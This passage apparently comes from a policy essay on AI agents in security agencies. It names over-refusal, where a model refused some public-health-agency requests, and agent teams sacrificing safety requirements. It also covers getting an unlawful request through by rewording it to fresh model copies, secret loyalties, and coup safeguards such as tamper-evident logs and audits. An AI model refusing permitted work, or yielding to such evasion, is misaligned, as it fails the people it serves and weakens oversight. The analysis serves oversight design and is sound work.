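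Giving courts the last word would also let one judge's ruling change the behaviour of every government AI agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. More generally, Kolt (2026) argues in *Superintelligence and Law* that as AI agents come to interpret and enforce law as well as being subject to it, legal doctrine could become more centralised, more brittle and easier for the agents to reshape. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) record discussions among more than forty scholars and do not try to present a consensus.

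Current agents also do not reliably follow rules. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI agents may not obey the law unless developers design them to. In the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues described earlier, teams of agents were more likely than single agents to sacrifice a safety requirement to save money.

That result is only indirect evidence about how agents would respond to unlawful orders. An agent could meet every requirement of a task that is itself unlawful, such as opening everybody's mail, so even a perfect score on this kind of test would provide little reassurance.

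An AI agent would also have to keep refusing when an official reworded an unlawful request. If it refuses 99 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, an official who tries 100 wordings has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one acceptance. A human subordinate would remember the first request and become suspicious, but an official could give each wording to a fresh copy of the model. A record of refused requests is therefore almost as useful as the refusals, provided that somebody outside the agency can read it.

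### A company that set conditions

An agency that depends on private companies for its AI also has to deal with their conditions. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department fought over two such conditions, first in public and then in court.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out how the dispute developed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and had a special version, Claude Gov, from March 2025. Claude Gov's terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

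In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, unless it agreed by the afternoon of 27 February. He also warned he might declare it essential to national security and compel it to cooperate. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

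The government's main argument, made by Trump and Hegseth, was that the commander-in-chief determines how the military fights and that a company must not have a veto. The department's negotiator, Emil Michael, said Anthropic had proposed that officials phone the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. He also feared that the company could disable or alter the model during an operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions, but argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI had made possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

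That second point is hard to dismiss, because many legal limits on surveillance date from a time when an agency could collect far more than its staff could read. If an agency can legally obtain the data and a model can read it all for a few thousand dollars, a promise to use AI only lawfully offers less protection than it appears to. But this is an argument for changing the law, which legislators would normally do in a democracy.

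The courts have so far disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and struck down the designation under one law. She found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under another law 2–1, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had reason to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

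Models that refuse too many requests are a problem. In 2025 the government's public health agency found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to help fix this. A sudden refusal during a battle would be far worse. But a refusal that results from a model's training is different from Anthropic shutting the model down remotely, and the record before Judge Lin contained no evidence that the company had that ability.

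On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

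A company's terms of use are not a democratic check in the usual sense. Voters did not choose Amodei and cannot remove him, and another company could use its terms to forbid something Congress had approved. But Anthropic was not overruling the government, which could buy from another company. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and Judge Lin agreed that the department was free to choose among them.

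The terms were also weaker than either side's public statements implied. They were only contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used Claude. If officials had used it to watch Americans, the company would probably not have found out. The terms therefore did little to raise p in the inequality.

Anthropic's refusal mattered mostly because it was public. Congress and voters learned that the department wanted no contractual limit on domestic surveillance beyond the law. In 1947, by contrast, the telegraph companies asked Defense Secretary James Forrestal to assure them they would not be prosecuted for giving the government their customers' telegrams. He did, and they kept secretly supplying them until 1975. A public refusal by any of them could have exposed the programme decades earlier. Refusing privately achieves much less. After September 2001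 the telephone company Qwest reportedly refused to give the NSA its customers' call records without a court order, but the NSA obtained other companies' records and the public heard nothing about it until 2006.

An agency that trained its own models, or downloaded a publicly available one, would not need to accept a supplier's terms. It could retrain a downloaded model to remove any built-in refusals. Agencies that buy models already have some of this freedom. Once Claude was on the department's systems, Anthropic's main remaining power was to withhold the next version. Suppliers can therefore slow an agency down and draw attention to what it wants, but they cannot supervise it for long.

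### Obedience to the elected leader

AGI that did exactly what the elected leader ordered would have prevented some of the clearest failures of elected control. The FBI could not have kept its detention list under a new name after Attorney General Biddle ordered it abolished, at least if Roosevelt had supported him. The CIA could not have falsely told Nixon that it had stopped opening mail. A newly elected government that wanted to change what its spies did could have changed the system's instructions in an afternoon.

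An AI system that obeyed the president would also have carried out the Huston Plan. The White House recalled Nixon's instructions after four days, partly because Hoover had objected. Human agents could not have organised many burglaries in that time, but an AI system could have broken into thousands of accounts and copied years of messages.

Officials also protected people by doing nothing. In September 1972 the White House counsel, John Dean, gave the tax commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred supporters of Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to Treasury Secretary George Shultz, who told him to ignore it, and Walters locked it in his safe. An AI system that obeyed Dean would have started the investigations.

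Much therefore depends on whose instructions the AI follows. The table applies four possible answers to the detention list of 1943, when an agency defied its overseers, and to the Huston Plan, in which a president wanted to misuse the agencies.

| Whom the AI obeys | Biddle's order to abolish the list | The Huston Plan |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's director | The list survives, as it did | Each director decides; Hoover would have refused |
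| The president | The list ends if Roosevelt supports Biddle | It goes ahead |
| The law, as the president's lawyers interpret it | The list ends, because Biddle found no authority for it | It goes ahead if they write an opinion approving it |
| The law, as courts would interpret it | Unclear, since no court had considered the list | The AI refuses the burglaries and mail opening |

Making a security agency's AI obey the president would help stop the agency from acting on its own, as Hoover's FBI did, because fewer people could refuse the president's orders. For the same reason, it would make it easier for a president like Nixon to misuse the agency. Human officials sometimes guarded against both problems by carrying out proper orders and stalling improper ones. They did this unreliably, and Hoover obstructed the orders of good and bad presidents for his own reasons. With AI, somebody has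 to decide in advance which orders the system will refuse, and whoever decides gains much of the power that reluctant officials used to share.

Requiring a second approval for intrusive operations would help with both failures, but it would also block more proper operations. Suppose a court approves 95 per cent of proper requests and 30 per cent of improper ones. If two independent courts both had to approve, only 9 per cent of improper requests would get through, but about 10 per cent of proper ones would fail. The gain depends on the approvers' independence. More than a dozen judges of the surveillance court approved the collection of telephone records, and more judges hearing the same one-sided evidence would have made little difference.

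Pakistan shows that AGI cannot make a security agency obey the elected leader against the will of whoever controls the computers. A prime minister would benefit greatly from an ISI that followed his orders, but the army would choose the ISI's systems, and it already gets the obedience it wants. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto turned the agency on politicians in the 1970s, which suggests that civilians might not use such control well.

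### The proposed safeguards

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes the most complete set of measures against such coups. Most of them would also help against an agency that only wanted to avoid supervision.

One option is to give several independent institutions access to the most capable AI, and to build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. A version of this began in August 2025, when Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the federal government, announced that Claude Gov would be available to all three branches. If the surveillance court had had such a system in 2006, along with the NSA's list of telephone numbers, it might have discovered the false description almost three years sooner. But an overseer should not depend on the executive for its AI. On 27 February 2026 the GSA suspended Anthropic's models on the platform it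 runs for federal agencies, on the president's instructions. His ban covered agencies and not Congress, but it showed how quickly a tool supplied through the executive can be withdrawn.

Tamper-evident logs would make it harder for an agency to alter its records unnoticed. A computer can turn any record into a short digital fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. Each new entry in the log includes the fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry changes the fingerprints of all later entries. The cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed the method in 1991, and their company later printed its fingerprints every week in the *New York Times*, where nobody could alter them. An agency could give a committee its daily fingerprint without revealing any secrets, and the committee could later check that the files it received were the originals.

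Such a log would have changed the history of the FBI's "Do Not File" burglaries and of the CIA's secret drug tests, whose files the agency destroyed in 1973. The log can show that somebody removed or altered an entry, but not that somebody failed to make one. To prevent such omissions, the AI would have to be unable to act without writing to the log.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) make a similar proposal in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They would enter every AI system in an independent register that names the person or organisation legally responsible for it. Software would check each action against the applicable law as it happened, and could withdraw a system's authority to act. They point out that an organisation's rules for its own AI can limit what the system can access, but do not settle under whose authority it acts. Much the same was true of the FBI under Hoover, which had strict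 internal rules on approving operations although no outsider had authorised the operations. Blycha and colleagues have not yet tested their design in practice, and they count defence use among its limits. A secret agency would also resist putting its systems in a register that outsiders could read.

Forethought wants independent auditors to examine models, their training data and their training code for secret loyalties. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that an agent will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving it any official power. The lawyers who reviewed COINTELPRO in 1974 worked from the FBI's summaries, and FBI agents sat on their committee. Auditors who could read the original files would have been a great improvement. AI auditors would also need protection from dismissal, since the inspectors general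 whom Trump fired in January 2025 lost access to their agencies' files overnight.

Buying critical systems from more than one supplier would limit the damage if one company had built in a secret loyalty. Forethought recommends this for military AI in particular. No episode in the history of the FBI or the ISI depended on a single supplier of technology, but Truman's failed plan to share the loyalty investigations between the Civil Service Commission and the FBI might have had a similar benefit, because two services that investigated separately could have contradicted each other. Having several suppliers also makes it easier for an agency to replace a company that objects, as the Defense Department did with Anthropic, so a principled supplier would have less influence.

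Finally, Forethought wants governments to publish rules for their own use of AI, including a ban on using it for partisan purposes. A clear rule would have helped most when presidents asked for political favours. When Johnson wanted the FBI to spy on the 1964 Democratic convention, an agent who objected had no published rule to point to. Rules that a president can change are weaker, as Harlan Stone's 1924 instruction showed. The rule Hegseth published in January 2026, which required the department's AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", added no limits on surveillance beyond those already in law.

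Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while seizing power, but argues that one person could not remove others, such as legislative oversight and terms of service that the technology enforces. One person could not repeal a statute either. If Congress wrote Anthropic's restriction on mass surveillance into law, the restriction would apply to every supplier and to models the agencies built themselves, and the decision would rest with legislators whom voters can remove.
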